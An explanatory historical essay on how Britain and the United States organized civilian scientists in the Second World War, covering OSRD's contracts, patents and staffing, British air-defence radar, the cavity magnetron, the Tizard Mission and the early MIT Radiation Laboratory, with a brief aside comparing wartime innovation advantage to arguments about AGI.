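# Allied scientific mobilization in the Second World War as an advantage in producing innovations

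## What was the Allied mobilization of science, and what advantage is claimed for it?

In the Allied mobilization of science, Britain and the United States organized civilian scientists between 1940 and 1945 to invent and improve weapons and study how they performed in combat. The main American agency was the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), led by the electrical engineer Vannevar Bush. It spent more than $536 million, mostly by paying universities and companies to do the research. The economists Gross and Sampat (2022), in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, put that at ten to a hundred times what the whole US government had been investing in research before. The results included microwave radar, mass-produced penicillin, the early work on the atomic bomb, and the proximity fuze, which uses a small radio set to explode a shell as it passes near its target.

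Many who took part believed that science had been decisive. Bush wrote in January 1946 that scientists, industrialists and officers together had created new weapons "on a scale which determined the outcome". Baxter (1968), in *Scientists Against Time*, the official history of OSRD first published in 1946, prints that verdict as a foreword and largely shares it, though he ranks the skill and valor of the fighting man first. Gross and Sampat warn that these witnesses, on whom they also rely, had postwar policies to promote and may not be fully objective.

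### Military research before 1940

Before 1940 the American armed services did most of their own research, in small laboratories. Some of it was very good. In 1922 two scientists at what became the Naval Research Laboratory noticed that a steamer on the Potomac distorted a radio signal, and by April 1937 the laboratory had a radar working at sea. Funding was modest, with a House committee allotting $100,000 to the project in 1935.

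Baxter describes the weaknesses of this system. Government pay and conditions attracted few outstanding scientists in peacetime, and when war came, routine testing threatened to overwhelm the laboratories. The services also put research under the offices that bought equipment. Bush told a congressional committee that research and buying were incompatible, because a buying office needs standard products and steady schedules, and new inventions disrupt both. Baxter adds that an office that does both tends to overrate its own work.

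The government also had little practice in hiring outsiders. Gross and Sampat find that it funded little outside research except in agriculture. The National Academy of Sciences could advise departments that asked, but its research council had no funds of its own for war work. The best model was the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, founded in 1915, which ran wind tunnels and placed a few contracts with universities. Bush chaired it. According to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), his new committee's decision in 1940 to ask universities to take on war projects large and small was the first of its kind in the nation's history.

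Britain started earlier because German bombers could reach it. According to the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), an official committee concluded in 1928 that listening for aircraft engines was the only method of detection with any hope of success. Late in 1934 H. E. Wimperis, the ministry's director of scientific research, pointed out that the warning system was still primitive, and the ministry set up a committee under the chemist Henry Tizard to ask what recent science could do for air defence. Within months the committee was pursuing an idea from Robert Watson-Watt, who studied the upper atmosphere with radio waves and thought they might also locate aircraft. His small team began experiments in May 1935, with £12,300 for the first year, and by the end of July it was detecting aircraft up to 39 miles away.

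### Chronology

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1934 | The Air Ministry forms the Tizard Committee on air defence. |
| September 1939 | War begins in Europe. A civilian research section starts work at the headquarters of RAF Fighter Command. |
| June 1940 | As France falls, President Roosevelt approves the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), which contracts civilian research for war. |
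| September 1940 | The Tizard Mission brings British secrets to Washington, including the cavity magnetron, a vacuum tube that produces powerful radio pulses at wavelengths of about 10 centimetres or less. |
| November 1940 | Work begins at the Radiation Laboratory, the microwave radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). |
| June 1941 | Roosevelt creates OSRD, which takes in NDRC and adds engineering development and military medicine. |
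| December 1941 | Japan attacks Pearl Harbor and the United States enters the war. |
| April 1942 | The US Navy gets its first antisubmarine operations research group. |
| May 1943 | OSRD transfers its work on atomic fission to the Army, which runs the Manhattan Project. |

The American agencies had thus been working for almost eighteen months when the country went to war. Baxter counts that head start among Roosevelt's most important strategic moves.

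The 1942 group did operations research, the scientific study of actual operations to improve how existing forces and equipment are used. The Operations Research Group's *ORG Summary Report* (1945) distinguishes this work from designing or producing weapons and describes its object as finding out how weapons "may best be used in actual operation". CNA, the research organization descended from the group, dates its start to 1 April 1942, when the physicist Philip Morse reported to naval headquarters in Boston to assemble a team. The British had coined the term "operational research" four years earlier, for work on radar.

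### How radar works

A radar set sends out a short pulse of radio waves and times the echo. Baxter compares this to shouting at a cliff with a stopwatch. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, 328 yards per microsecond (a millionth of a second). Since the pulse travels out and back, the distance to the target is half the speed multiplied by the delay. An echo that returns after one microsecond comes from 164 yards away, and one that returns after 200 microseconds comes from about 18.6 miles away. The transmitter must wait for the echo before sending the next pulse, which would otherwise drown it out. In the simplest sets, the outgoing pulse and the echo appear as two spots of light on a cathode-ray tube, and the operator reads the range from the gap between them.

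The echo is very faint because the pulse spreads out on its way to the target and the reflection spreads out again on the way back. The power that reaches the receiver therefore falls with the fourth power of the distance, so doubling the range by increasing transmitter power alone takes sixteen times as much power.

Direction is harder to measure than range. The operator has to swing a beam until the echo is strongest, and a narrow beam gives a more accurate angle than a broad one. The width of the beam in radians is roughly the wavelength (the distance from one wave crest to the next) divided by the width of the antenna. A beam of about six degrees, or a tenth of a radian, therefore needs an antenna about 120 metres across at a wavelength of 12 metres, 15 metres across at 1.5 metres, and 1 metre across at 10 centimetres.

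Britain's first coastal radar stations worked at wavelengths of 11 to 13 metres and floodlit a wide area instead of sending out a narrow beam. They could measure range to within a mile or two, but according to the Air Ministry history, one station alone might place an aircraft as much as 20 miles from its true position. Microwave radar, which works at about 10 centimetres or less, could form a narrow beam with an antenna small enough for a ship or an aircraft. A narrow beam also picks up less clutter from the ground and the sea, and it can distinguish two neighbouring targets. Engineers had no tube with enough power at such short wavelengths until the magnetron in 1940.

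### From idea to fielded weapon

A laboratory set that shows an echo is still a long way from a weapon. Fielding means getting a working device into the hands of trained units in useful numbers, and the path to it has roughly seven stages:

1. Research, in which scientists establish that the principle works.
2. Development, in which engineers turn the principle into a model that survives rough use.
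3. Trial production of enough units for a test. For a radar this could be a single set, for rockets it could be thousands.
4. A field test under service conditions, on which the decision to manufacture depends.
5. Mass production.
6. Training of the people who will operate and repair the device.
7. Tactics, meaning a worked-out way of fighting with it.

The stages overlap, and a project can fail at any of them. The US Navy almost missed the possibilities of rockets because it misjudged the early models, according to the chapter *Research and Development* in its administrative history of the war. Gross and Sampat recount that OSRD learned to send scientists to field tests because military testers left on their own frequently misused a device or drew the wrong conclusion from it. Improving an existing weapon usually takes less time, and engineers can often do it without scientists.

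British air defence shows the whole sequence. Radar research began in May 1935, and development moved in 1936 to Bawdsey Manor on the Suffolk coast, which had room for taller aerial towers. That same year, before any chain of stations existed, a few RAF officers and a scientist at Biggin Hill airfield began working out how fighters might use radar reports to intercept bombers. Their trials lasted up to two years, and all of Fighter Command adopted the resulting method. Training also mattered, and the Bawdsey team found that airmen with six months of daily practice read the sets better than the scientists did. Five stations were ready by 1938, and from Easter 1939 the chain kept watch over the North Sea approaches day and night.

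Almost four years passed between the first experiment and the start of continuous watch. This was close to what people concerned with military science had expected before the war. Baxter writes that they assumed a new weapon needed at least four years from first idea to quantity production, and more time for training and tactics. The First World War seemed to support this, since poison gas and the tank were the only important weapons developed after the fighting began. If the assumption was right, science could do little in a short war, because a country would have to fight with the kinds of weapons it had at the start.

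### The claimed advantage

The mobilization is said to have given the Allies an innovation-generating advantage, a military edge that comes from inventing, improving and adapting faster than the enemy. A single superior weapon gives a lead only until the enemy copies it or finds a countermeasure, which is any device or tactic that defeats it. Suppose, for illustration, that the enemy needs six months to answer each new device. A side that fields a new device every two years then holds the lead a quarter of the time, while a side that fields one every six months holds it continuously. If the enemy learns to answer in three months, the second side holds the lead only half the time, even if the enemy invents nothing better.

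A rich state may decide that it doesn't need an edge in innovation. In 1858 the Controller of the Royal Navy held that Britain had no interest in adopting any important change in warships until a foreign power forced it to. Britain could let a rival move first and then build more ships than that rival. This advantage in production is easy to mistake for one in innovation when the same side has both, as in the Second World War. The atomic bomb also makes it hard to separate an advantage in weapons from one in innovation, because it was clearly a superior weapon but began as one of dozens of research programmes in the same contract system.

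The distinction has come up again in arguments about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most intellectual work at or above human level. One argument is that AGI would give a state a military advantage by producing innovations, as the wartime laboratories did, without being a weapon itself.

The claim that the Allies had "better science" in the war is too vague to test, because it can mean several things that need not go together. It is more useful when split into three claims: the Allies invented more than the Axis, fielded their inventions faster, and adapted faster. Even if all three are true, how much they mattered remains an open question, because the Allies also far outproduced the Axis.

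The claim about invention is the least secure of the three. Gross and Sampat count nearly 8,000 inventions and some 3,000 patents from OSRD's research, but these totals are weak evidence of an Allied advantage without comparable German figures, and they give a minor circuit the same weight as a new kind of radar. Radar is also a reason for caution, because by September 1939 the United States, Britain, France and Germany had all made great progress with it, each in secret and independently. The difference between the two sides in radar evidently did not come from who had the idea or who had it first.

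The natural measure for fielding is the time from the start of work until trained units have useful numbers of the device, with the prewar four years as a benchmark. The start date is hard to choose. American microwave radar looks very quick if counted from November 1940, but the Radiation Laboratory already had a British tube when it opened, and the years of work behind that tube belong to the Allied total. Arrival in a theatre of war is not quite the end of the process either. An American Army radar detected the Japanese aircraft on their way to Pearl Harbor, but the defenders got no benefit from it.

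Adaptation is measured by the time between an enemy's move and a working response to it. The response may be a new device, a modified old one, or a different way of flying a patrol or routing a convoy, which needs no factory and can take effect in weeks. Operations research therefore counts as much as laboratory work. Judging Allied adaptation also requires looking at the enemy's record, because a quick Allied response was worth little if the Germans or Japanese countered it just as quickly.

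## How did Britain and the United States put their scientists to work?

The new research committee, NDRC, began in the summer of 1940 with eight members, no laboratories and no precedent. At its first meeting, on 2 July, the members decided to pay universities and companies for research rather than run their own laboratories. They could then start with scientists who already had equipment and assistants, but first they had to find out who could do what. Frank Jewett, head of Bell Telephone Laboratories and of the National Academy of Sciences, wrote to 725 colleges and universities to ask about their staff and facilities. James Conant, president of Harvard, asked fifty of the best equipped for more detail. By early August, according to Baxter, the staff had turned the replies into a directory they called "the Bible".

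### From idea to contract

A project could begin with the military describing a need and leaving the method to a scientist. At a meeting of NDRC's chemistry division on 3 October 1940, members heard that the Navy needed a portable instrument to measure the oxygen in the gas its airmen breathed. The chemist Linus Pauling, who was at the meeting, thought about the problem for several days. He decided that oxygen's response to a magnet set it apart from other common gases, and designed an instrument around that property. The California Institute of Technology (Caltech) then developed it under an NDRC contract.

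The formal process for awarding a contract was short. Ideas came from the armed services, Allied governments and NDRC's own sections, which were small groups of civilian specialists that each covered one subject. A section turned an idea into a proposal that gave a plan, possible contractors, a likely cost and a time limit, and the committee voted on proposals every week. After NDRC became part of OSRD in June 1941, the committee could only "advise and assist the Director", according to Prologue Magazine, and Bush made the final decision. He could also approve urgent requests immediately. Bush later wrote that most of the worthwhile programmes had started in the sections, where civilian specialists met officers who knew the problem in the field.

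In medical research, by contrast, laboratories sent in their own proposals, and committees of medical researchers gave each one a letter grade. This was an early large-scale use of peer review.

A project could pass review within a week. OSRD then sent a letter of intent, which let the contractor start work before signing a contract. Irvin Stewart, OSRD's executive secretary, wrote that contractors almost always started this way, weeks or months before signing. The committee had worked like this from the beginning. It approved chemistry contracts with nineteen institutions on 29 August 1940, and research was under way on campuses across the country when the September term began.

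Contracts ran for short periods, such as six months, with an informal understanding that OSRD would extend them if the work went well. The contractor agreed to study a stated problem and report the findings by a certain date, but the contract did not prescribe a method. In a December 1945 letter to Senator Harley Kilgore, quoted in Owens (1994), *The Counterproductive Management of Science in the Second World War*, Bush explained that the contract could not contain specifications or be put out to competitive bidding because neither side knew in advance what the research would find or cost. He said that the contractor fulfilled the contract by applying his skill and reporting the results, and that the government paid him even if he failed to solve the problem.

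Without the usual ways of holding a supplier to account, OSRD relied on choosing contractors with a good reputation, watching their progress and deciding every few months whether to continue. This approach suited a search for new devices, because a fixed specification would have ruled out anything nobody had thought of yet. It also favoured institutions that were already well known.

It is harder to say how much time the system saved. Much of the evidence comes from Stewart, who devised the procedure. Baxter praises it too, but adds that a small agency was bound to be quicker than a big one. Bush or Stewart was always available to make a decision that might have taken a large department two weeks.

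### Overhead and patents

The U.S. Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) paid for research contracts on a "no-profit, no-loss" principle, according to Azoulay, Gross and Sampat (2025), in *Indirect Cost Recovery in U.S. Innovation Policy*. It repaid salaries, equipment and supplies directly, and from 1942 it added a standard payment for overhead, meaning shared costs such as buildings and administration. This payment equaled 50 percent of a contract's salaries for universities and 100 percent for firms, which received more because they had to pay taxes.

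These rates were rough. James Killian, who later became president of MIT, called the correct rate a "metaphysical concept". OSRD's few auditors could check only the largest contractors, and by the end of the war they had found that 51 percent of these owed the government a refund for overpayment. Using rough rates was still sensible because it saved time, and OSRD could recover overpayments later.

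Patents caused more trouble, because NDRC's first contracts let the government alone decide whether to patent an invention and who would own it, on the principle that the public should own what it had paid for. Several companies refused to sign. NDRC was asking them to move their best people from their own work to its problems at cost, often in a field where the company had already spent years and large sums of money. Some contracts would pay only for a small change to something the company had already invented. The company might then be unable to use the result in its own business, while the government licensed a competitor to do so.

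After long negotiations, NDRC drafted a second, longer version, known as the "long form". It kept the original, now called the "short form", for contracts in which the government supplied much of the equipment, staff and training.

| | Long form | Short form |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether to apply for a patent | The contractor. If it declines, the government may apply. | The government |
| Who owns the invention | The contractor, if it applies. Otherwise the government. | Normally the government, which can leave rights with the contractor if the invention grew out of the contractor's own know-how |
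| What the other side receives | A free licence. The government's covers only military and national defence uses. | Whatever the government decides |
| Where OSRD used it | Most work by private companies | Large university laboratories for radar, rockets and submarine detection, and medical research |

The long form was a concession by NDRC, which had tried and failed to get a licence for every government use. A civilian department that wanted the invention would still have needed the owner's permission. Gross and Sampat (2021) note in *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy* that companies with advanced skills often expect to keep their patents, but many critics, including Kilgore in 1943, have argued that the public should own or freely use what it pays for. Bush decided that he needed the companies' cooperation more than public rights to their inventions.

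For atomic research, by contrast, Roosevelt directed in the summer of 1942 that the government should control the project through patents as far as possible, according to the official history by the Manhattan District (1946), the Army organization that took over the work. Government patent lawyers began converting the earlier long-form contracts to the short form, retroactive to each contract's start date, and were still doing so in December 1946.

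### Money and people

In June 1940 Bush suggested at a breakfast meeting that the committee might spend $5 million in its first year, which some of those present thought was very high. Its budget was $6.2 million in the fiscal year 1940–41, $39.6 million in 1941–42 and $142.5 million in 1942–43. Gross and Sampat count more than 2,500 contracts in the eventual total of $536 million, an average of roughly $200,000 each. A few contracts were much larger and paid for whole laboratories.

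Money was rarely short. When Congress was late with its appropriations in July 1941, MIT's trustees promised half a million dollars to cover salaries at the Radiation Laboratory, and John D. Rockefeller Jr. personally promised another half million. Federal funds arrived soon afterwards.

The main limit on OSRD's research was the supply of scientists. By October 1941, two months before the United States entered the war, the research had already involved 78 percent of the country's top physicists and 52 percent of its top chemists, judging by the biographical directory *American Men of Science*. Stewart's figures do not show how much of their time these scientists gave, but they imply that few eminent physicists were left to recruit. When the budget more than tripled in the following fiscal year, most of the additional physicists must have been younger or less well known.

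At first NDRC hoped to leave scientists in their own laboratories, which most of them preferred. This worked for some problems. But chemists who each knew a small part of their field gained a great deal from working side by side, and work on radar and rockets needed airfields or firing ranges. OSRD therefore paid for large central laboratories as well. The university that held the contract sometimes did little more than house the laboratory. Frederick Terman of Stanford ran the Radio Research Laboratory at Harvard, which worked on jamming enemy radar, and more of its staff came from California institutions than from Harvard.

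The draft was a constant threat to the younger staff. Congress had rejected a blanket exemption for scientists and left each case to one of about 6,800 local boards. By the end of 1942, OSRD had supported deferment requests for 3,602 scientific and technical workers, and all but sixteen had obtained a deferment. In October 1942, Bush proposed an official list of research workers whom the boards should leave in their jobs. He waited four months for an answer, but the list then protected most people until February 1944, when Roosevelt ordered the boards to review every deferment for men under 26.

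### One approach or several

Bush's first condition for any project was that it would help to win the current war. He put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets because he thought the bomb was more likely to be ready in time. For the same reason, OSRD mostly funded applied research. Conant believed that basic research should be done before a crisis, and that in wartime scientists have to use what they already know.

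Once OSRD had chosen a problem, it had to decide how many ways of solving it to support. If five methods each have a 30 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 83 percent, provided that they succeed or fail independently. Trying them one after another gives the same odds and costs less if an early attempt succeeds, but it may take five times as long. Parallel work is therefore worth the money when nobody can tell which method is best and delay is dangerous. OSRD faced this situation in atomic research in May 1942, when it was supporting five ways to make the explosive material for a bomb. It later abandoned two of them.

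Radar was a different kind of problem because physicists already understood the basic science. Once Britain had supplied the cavity magnetron, the task was mainly to apply and refine it. OSRD therefore concentrated the work at MIT, where the same laboratory built sets, learned from their faults and built better ones.

Gross and Sampat argue for parallel research on the grounds that, in a crisis, spending too much on research costs less than spending too little. This is convincing for money but less so for scientists, because OSRD could not hire more of the best ones at any price. Rival projects can also hinder each other. For example, some companies may have been slow to build plants for natural penicillin because OSRD was also supporting a synthetic version that could have made the plants worthless.

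### Contact with the factories and the front

Bush set up a small unit, at first called the "few-quick" organization, to find companies that could quickly make a few copies of a promising laboratory model for a field test. It preferred companies that could go on to mass production if the test went well, so that the work would not have to move to another manufacturer. The unit also had to make sure that the copies were rugged enough for service. Baxter describes scientists who writhed as they watched their delicate equipment being handled roughly in these tests.

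OSRD depended on liaison officers to learn what the forces needed. The Army, the Navy or both assigned at least one officer to each project to pass on information, arrange tests and help with the move to production. The right person was hard to find in such large organizations. In the Navy, for example, one bureau was responsible for the gun turrets on aircraft and another supplied the gunsights. It was even harder to keep the same officer on a project, because one who had learned the subject might leave for sea duty before the scientist's next visit. Gross and Sampat find that contacts at several levels of the hierarchy eased this problem but never solved it.

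Scientists had even less contact with the strategists. From May 1942 Bush chaired a committee on new weapons under the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services. The committee met 59 times, and one of its subcommittees became the main planning group for radar. Yet Baxter concludes that the committee never had contact with the officers who planned operations. This mattered because anyone planning an invasion a year ahead needs to know what equipment will exist by then.

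Relations with Britain were easier. NDRC opened an office in London while the United States was still neutral, and 26 American scientists visited Britain in its first nine months. The British opened their own office in Washington in April 1941 under the physicist Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist. The two sides discussed a division of labour in which Britain, being close to the fighting, would do more of the quick development and the Americans more of the long-range research. The exchange also gave American scientists more potential customers. An inventor turned down by the Navy could try the Army and then the British, so a good device was less likely to be dropped because one office doubted it. Nobody can count the ideas this saved, but it was probably among the alliance's more valuable effects on innovation.

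By January 1942 Bush had concluded that scientists would have to go overseas with new equipment. A scientist on the spot could guard against two mistakes by commanders. If a crew installed a device badly and it failed in its first action, the commander might reject it for good. If a device did brilliantly, as the radio-controlled Azon bomb did against a viaduct on the Brenner Pass, he might take it for a miracle weapon and demand things it could not do.

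Until Bush created the Office of Field Service in October 1943 to organize this work, the laboratories sent people out themselves, and the services often tried to keep them. The Radiation Laboratory lost about a hundred staff to the services in its first two years. Under the new arrangement the scientists were on loan. They wore Army uniforms with a "Scientific Consultant" shoulder patch but remained civilians, so that they could speak freely to a general or a private and nobody could give them routine duties. When the Navy asked for sixteen specialists in radar countermeasures for the Normandy invasion, they and their equipment were on the way within five days. By 1943 Bush thought the forces probably needed scientists more to help them use the equipment they had than to research new weapons.

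### The British system

British scientists worked in many separate groups, with no equivalent of OSRD, and got much of their money through military channels. Ministries ran important laboratories of their own. The main one for RAF radar was the Telecommunications Research Establishment, which grew out of Watson-Watt's team at Bawdsey. According to the University of Manchester's *Telecommunications Research Establishment (T.R.E)*, the group moved to Dundee when war broke out, to Worth Matravers on the south coast in May 1940, and to Malvern in the west of England in about May 1942.

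Ministries also appointed scientists as advisers. Watson-Watt became scientific adviser on telecommunications to the Ministry of Aircraft Production. In that role, he travelled to the United States to advise on the severe inadequacies of American air defences (University of Edinburgh, 2024).

The best-known British practice was the "Sunday Soviet", a weekly meeting named after the Russian word for a council. A. P. Rowe, the head of the radar laboratory, started these meetings in 1940 by inviting senior officers to spend Sundays with his scientists and engineers. They were held in a hotel in Swanage and later at Malvern, where they continued until the end of the war. Bournemouth University's *A.P.Rowe and his 'Sunday Soviets'* describes them as very informal. Even the most junior staff could suggest ideas, and most of the people with the power to decide were in the room, so they could adopt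 a good idea immediately. In the United States, a scientist had to go from bureau to bureau to find the equivalent people.

In his 1968 foreword to Baxter's history, Bush called British research fragmented, though he added that the British had made it work. He preferred his own system, OSRD, and believed its great strength was independence, because its scientists could pursue ideas that no service had asked for. His main example was the proximity fuze, which he thought would never have come through conventional channels. But the Americans' spare capacity may have mattered as much as their organization. Bush himself says the British started work on the fuze and left the electronic version to the Americans because the British already had plenty to do and it was a gamble against great odds.

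The British had some advantages over the Americans. Their scientists could more easily talk to men just back from the front, and their scientific effort had a direct link to the War Council, which Bush's committee on new weapons never achieved with American planners. Bush also thought Britain managed its young scientists better. In the First World War it had sent the physicist Henry Moseley to the trenches, where he was soon killed, and it did not repeat that mistake in the Second.

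These judgements come mostly from Americans, and the two countries' circumstances were too different for a fair ranking. Britain was under attack and short of resources, while the United States had a year and a half of peace in which to organize. The two systems also complemented each other. British scientists had started earlier and had experience of combat, and the Americans contributed engineering and mass production. Baxter admits that for some time the Americans received more than they gave.

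### Frictions and a partial record

According to Gross and Sampat, the Naval Research Laboratory regarded NDRC as a competitor, and Bush overcame its resistance by winning the support of other Navy offices. Baxter, by contrast, writes that NDRC was free of the disputes over territory that new agencies in Washington usually got into. Conflict between the Navy and civilian scientists may also have harmed the war effort. Owens recommends Montgomery Meigs's 1990 book, *Slide Rules and Submarines*, for its account of how antagonism between the Navy and civilian experts slowed the war against the submarine.

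OSRD's own divisions also fought over work. Using radar to aim guns involved both the radar and fire-control divisions, and each wanted the project. They settled one such dispute with a joint venture, and Bush ended another by decree.

Ten states also received 90 percent of the contract money. NDRC's leaders expected criticism for this but accepted it because they wanted contractors who needed the fewest new people and buildings, and those were mostly institutions that were already strong. Owens argues that the contract system, which let Bush mobilize so quickly, also led to an uncontrolled spread of arrangements between government and private contractors, and that this undercut Bush's hopes for civilian oversight after the war.

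Much of what historians know about OSRD comes from people who ran it or worked for it. These sources include Baxter's history, Stewart's administrative history, and accounts by Bush and Conant. Their likely bias matters less for the budgets, the number of contracts and the patent terms, which historians can check in the archives. Gross and Sampat have used archival records to compile data on all the contracts. The claims that the procedures saved months, and that scientists and officers became true partners, depend much more on testimony.

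Owens tried to avoid this problem by reading Stewart's contract files, which are in alphabetical order by contractor and so, he thinks, less influenced by what the leaders considered important. The files gave him the impression that engineering was often more important than science, and that the ability to move comfortably among universities, government, the military and industry mattered most of all.

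## How did the MIT Radiation Laboratory turn one device into over a hundred radar systems?

The device was the cavity magnetron, which physicists John Randall and Harry Boot first ran at the University of Birmingham on 21 February 1940. It produced 400 watts at a wavelength of 10 centimetres. The US Navy's best tube for such short waves, the klystron, produced about 10 watts.

### The cavity magnetron

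The main part of the tube is a copper block with a round chamber in the middle and six or eight smaller round cavities spaced around it. A narrow slot connects each cavity to the chamber. A hot rod called the cathode runs down the centre and gives off electrons. A high voltage pulls the electrons towards the copper, and a magnet bends their paths so that they circle the rod on the way.

As the electrons sweep past the slots, they set up an oscillating electric field in the cavities, much as air blown across the neck of a bottle makes the air inside it hum. The field speeds up some electrons and slows others, gathering them into spoke-shaped bunches that rotate around the chamber. At the right voltage, each bunch reaches a slot just as the field there opposes its motion, so it loses energy to the field and keeps the oscillation going. A small loop of wire in one cavity draws off the power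 for the antenna.

The size of the cavities sets the wavelength. Grant, Watts and Thompson recount in *Microwave energy generation advances which enabled the development of WWII airborne radar* that Randall had bought a translation of Heinrich Hertz's book on electric waves. Hertz's wire loop resonated at a wavelength about eight times its diameter, so a wavelength of 10 centimetres called for cavities about 12 millimetres across. Some researchers doubt this story and think the idea came from the klystron, which the Birmingham group already knew well. More importantly, Randall and Boot did away with the glass bulb that enclosed earlier magnetrons and made the copper block itself the wall of the vacuum chamber, so they could cool it directly and run much more power through it.

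Their tube was still laboratory apparatus, with wax seals, a pump that ran constantly to hold the vacuum, and a large electromagnet. In April 1940 the Admiralty, which had paid for the research, asked the General Electric Company (GEC) for a version that needed neither the pump nor the electromagnet. GEC, a British firm unrelated to the American General Electric, employed Eric Megaw, the leading British expert on magnetrons, at its Wembley laboratory. On 6 May, four days before Germany invaded France, a French engineer brought Megaw samples of a tube with an oxide-coated cathode, which gave more power and lasted longer. Megaw's group combined this cathode with the Birmingham cavities, sealed the tube permanently and fitted a permanent magnet.

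The new tube gave 3 kilowatts, then 10, and within months 25. These figures are for short pulses, whereas the 400 watts at Birmingham was continuous. A radar that transmits for one microsecond a thousand times a second is on only a thousandth of the time, so 10 kilowatts in each pulse averages 10 watts. The low average power keeps the tube from overheating, while the target still reflects a pulse sent at full power. The physicist Edward Appleton later gave Megaw most of the credit for making the magnetron fit for service.

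### Why earlier magnetrons had led nowhere

The magnetron was more than twenty years old by then. *The Magnetron and the Beginnings of the Microwave Age* (Brittain, 1985) traces it to 1916, when it offered a new way to control the current in a vacuum tube, and calls it "a device of little promise". Others had already added cavities to it. In Japan, an eight-cavity tube designed by Nakajima in 1939 produced 500 watts at 10 centimetres, slightly more than the first Birmingham tube. Two Soviet engineers, Alekseev and Malairov, got 300 watts at 9 centimetres.

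Nakajima's results did not appear in print before the war. The Soviet pair published theirs in 1940, and engineers at the German firm Telefunken knew the design well. But in February 1940, the month Randall and Boot succeeded, Hermann Göring ordered German developers to concentrate on longer-wavelength radar.

Grant and colleagues point out that in 1939 no country had a compact magnetron that could produce 10-kilowatt pulses at such wavelengths and be mass-produced. Britain had one by the autumn of 1940, largely because the Admiralty already wanted it for radar and had brought in a firm that knew how to make tubes. Japan had the basic idea at least as early, so Britain led more in development than in invention.

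### The Tizard Mission

Britain did not have the money or the factories to exploit the magnetron fully, so Churchill sent Tizard to Washington with a small party of scientists and officers to offer British secrets and ask for industrial help. According to Brittain, the British hesitated to share the magnetron in particular because they feared that German intelligence would get the design. The party travelled through Canada and carried its papers and samples in a black tin trunk. Besides the magnetron, it brought British work on the jet engine and the proximity fuze, and a memorandum from Birmingham with calculations that an aircraft could carry an atomic bomb.

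In mid-September, the American Army and Navy gave NDRC permission to talk to the visitors, though neither service expected to learn much about radar. NDRC's microwave committee was more eager. Its chairman, Alfred Loomis, was a wealthy banker who had become a physicist and ran a private laboratory at Tuxedo Park, New York. The committee had spent the summer studying microwaves but lacked a powerful enough tube.

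The British disclosed the secret to Loomis at the Wardman Park Hotel in Washington, according to MIT News' *How the Tizard Mission paved the way for research at MIT* (2015). Edward Bowen, a radar scientist who had worked under Watson-Watt, brought out the magnetron and explained that it gave a thousand times the power of the American klystrons. Hackaday's *Remembering the MIT Radiation Laboratory* (2022) gives 6 October as the date Bell Telephone Laboratories ran it at Whippany, New Jersey. The magnetron produced about 15 kilowatts at a wavelength of 10 centimetres.

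By then Loomis's committee and the British had already agreed on a programme of three projects, much of it over a weekend at Tuxedo Park. A radar for night fighters came first, because German bombers were attacking British cities at night. The others were a radar to aim anti-aircraft guns and a long-range navigation system. The committee also decided to copy the British and set up a central laboratory staffed largely by physicists.

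MIT had space and was close to an airport and the sea, which were useful for testing. Its president, Karl Compton, who also sat on NDRC, worried about the effect on the campus but agreed on 17 October. NDRC approved an initial $455,000 eight days later, then recruited at a conference on applied nuclear physics at MIT that month. Nuclear physicists were useful because many of them had built particle accelerators and so knew how to handle powerful high-frequency radio equipment. They also suited the laboratory's cover story. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the name "Radiation Laboratory" was meant to suggest nuclear physics, which most people thought too immature to affect the war.

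When the laboratory began work, Loomis's committee had already ordered the main parts of the first radar from industrial laboratories, and Bowen stayed on to explain what a night fighter needed. Some of the first recruits expected to finish the basic research in nine to twelve months and go home.

### What shorter waves made possible

The beam width of a dish antenna, in degrees, is typically about 70 times the wavelength divided by the dish's diameter. A simpler rule, which gives the width in radians as wavelength divided by diameter, is equivalent to a factor of 57, but most dishes have somewhat wider beams because the radio waves do not fill them evenly to the edge. The exact factor depends on the design. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Radar Antennas* (2002) gives the example of an antenna 5 metres across with a 12-degree beam at a wavelength of 1 metre, a factor of 60.

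A dish 0.75 metres across fits in the nose of an aircraft. With a factor of 70, the rule gives these results:

| Wavelength | Beam from a 0.75-metre dish | Width of that beam 10 miles away | Dish needed for a 9.3-degree beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 metres | No useful beam (the rule gives 140 degrees) | – | 11.25 metres |
| 10 centimetres | 9.3 degrees | 1.6 miles | 0.75 metres |
| 3 centimetres | 2.8 degrees | 0.5 miles | 0.23 metres |

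At a wavelength of 1.5 metres, a fighter's radar would have needed a dish about as wide as a Spitfire's wingspan to produce a beam as narrow as a small dish produced at 10 centimetres.

This mattered most when the target was another aircraft. A metre-wave set on a fighter sends radio waves in almost every direction, including straight down. The ground returns a huge echo, which hides the echo of anything farther away than the ground below. A fighter at 10,000 feet could therefore detect a bomber at no more than about two miles. A narrow beam pointed ahead largely avoids the ground. It also puts more of the transmitter's power on the target, and an enemy usually has to be within the beam to jam the radar.

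Radar with a narrow beam could also map its surroundings. As the antenna rotates, a display called a plan position indicator shows each echo at its distance and direction from the centre, so the operator sees the area as if from above. With a wide beam, the echoes would smear into arcs.

Shorter wavelengths also made ships easier to detect. Some of a radar's waves travel directly to the target, while others reflect off the sea first. The reflection inverts the waves, so the two sets cancel out close to the surface. They first reinforce each other at an angle above the horizontal, in radians, of about the wavelength divided by four times the antenna's height. For an antenna 20 metres above the water and a wavelength of 1.5 metres, the lowest strong part of the beam is about 190 metres above the sea at a distance of 10 kilometres. With a wavelength of 10 centimetres, it is only about 12 metres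 above the sea, low enough to detect a ship.

The US Army's prewar long-wave set remained the most widely used early-warning radar throughout the war, according to the National Defense Research Committee's 1946 summary report on radar. The Radiation Laboratory did not attempt a microwave replacement until 1942, because the first magnetrons were too weak for the long ranges early warning required.

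### Inside the laboratory

The first microwave set, on the roof of an MIT building, picked up echoes from the Boston skyline on 4 January 1941. It used separate antennas for sending and receiving, and the two would not fit in an aircraft. A single antenna needed a switch that would protect the delicate receiver from the outgoing pulse, then let in the faint echo a few microseconds later. The laboratory had a working switch within a week. On 7 February a set designed for aircraft tracked a small plane out to 2½ miles, and in March the laboratory flew one in a bomber. It detected ships so clearly that the staff began work on a radar for searching the sea, which had not been one of the three original projects.

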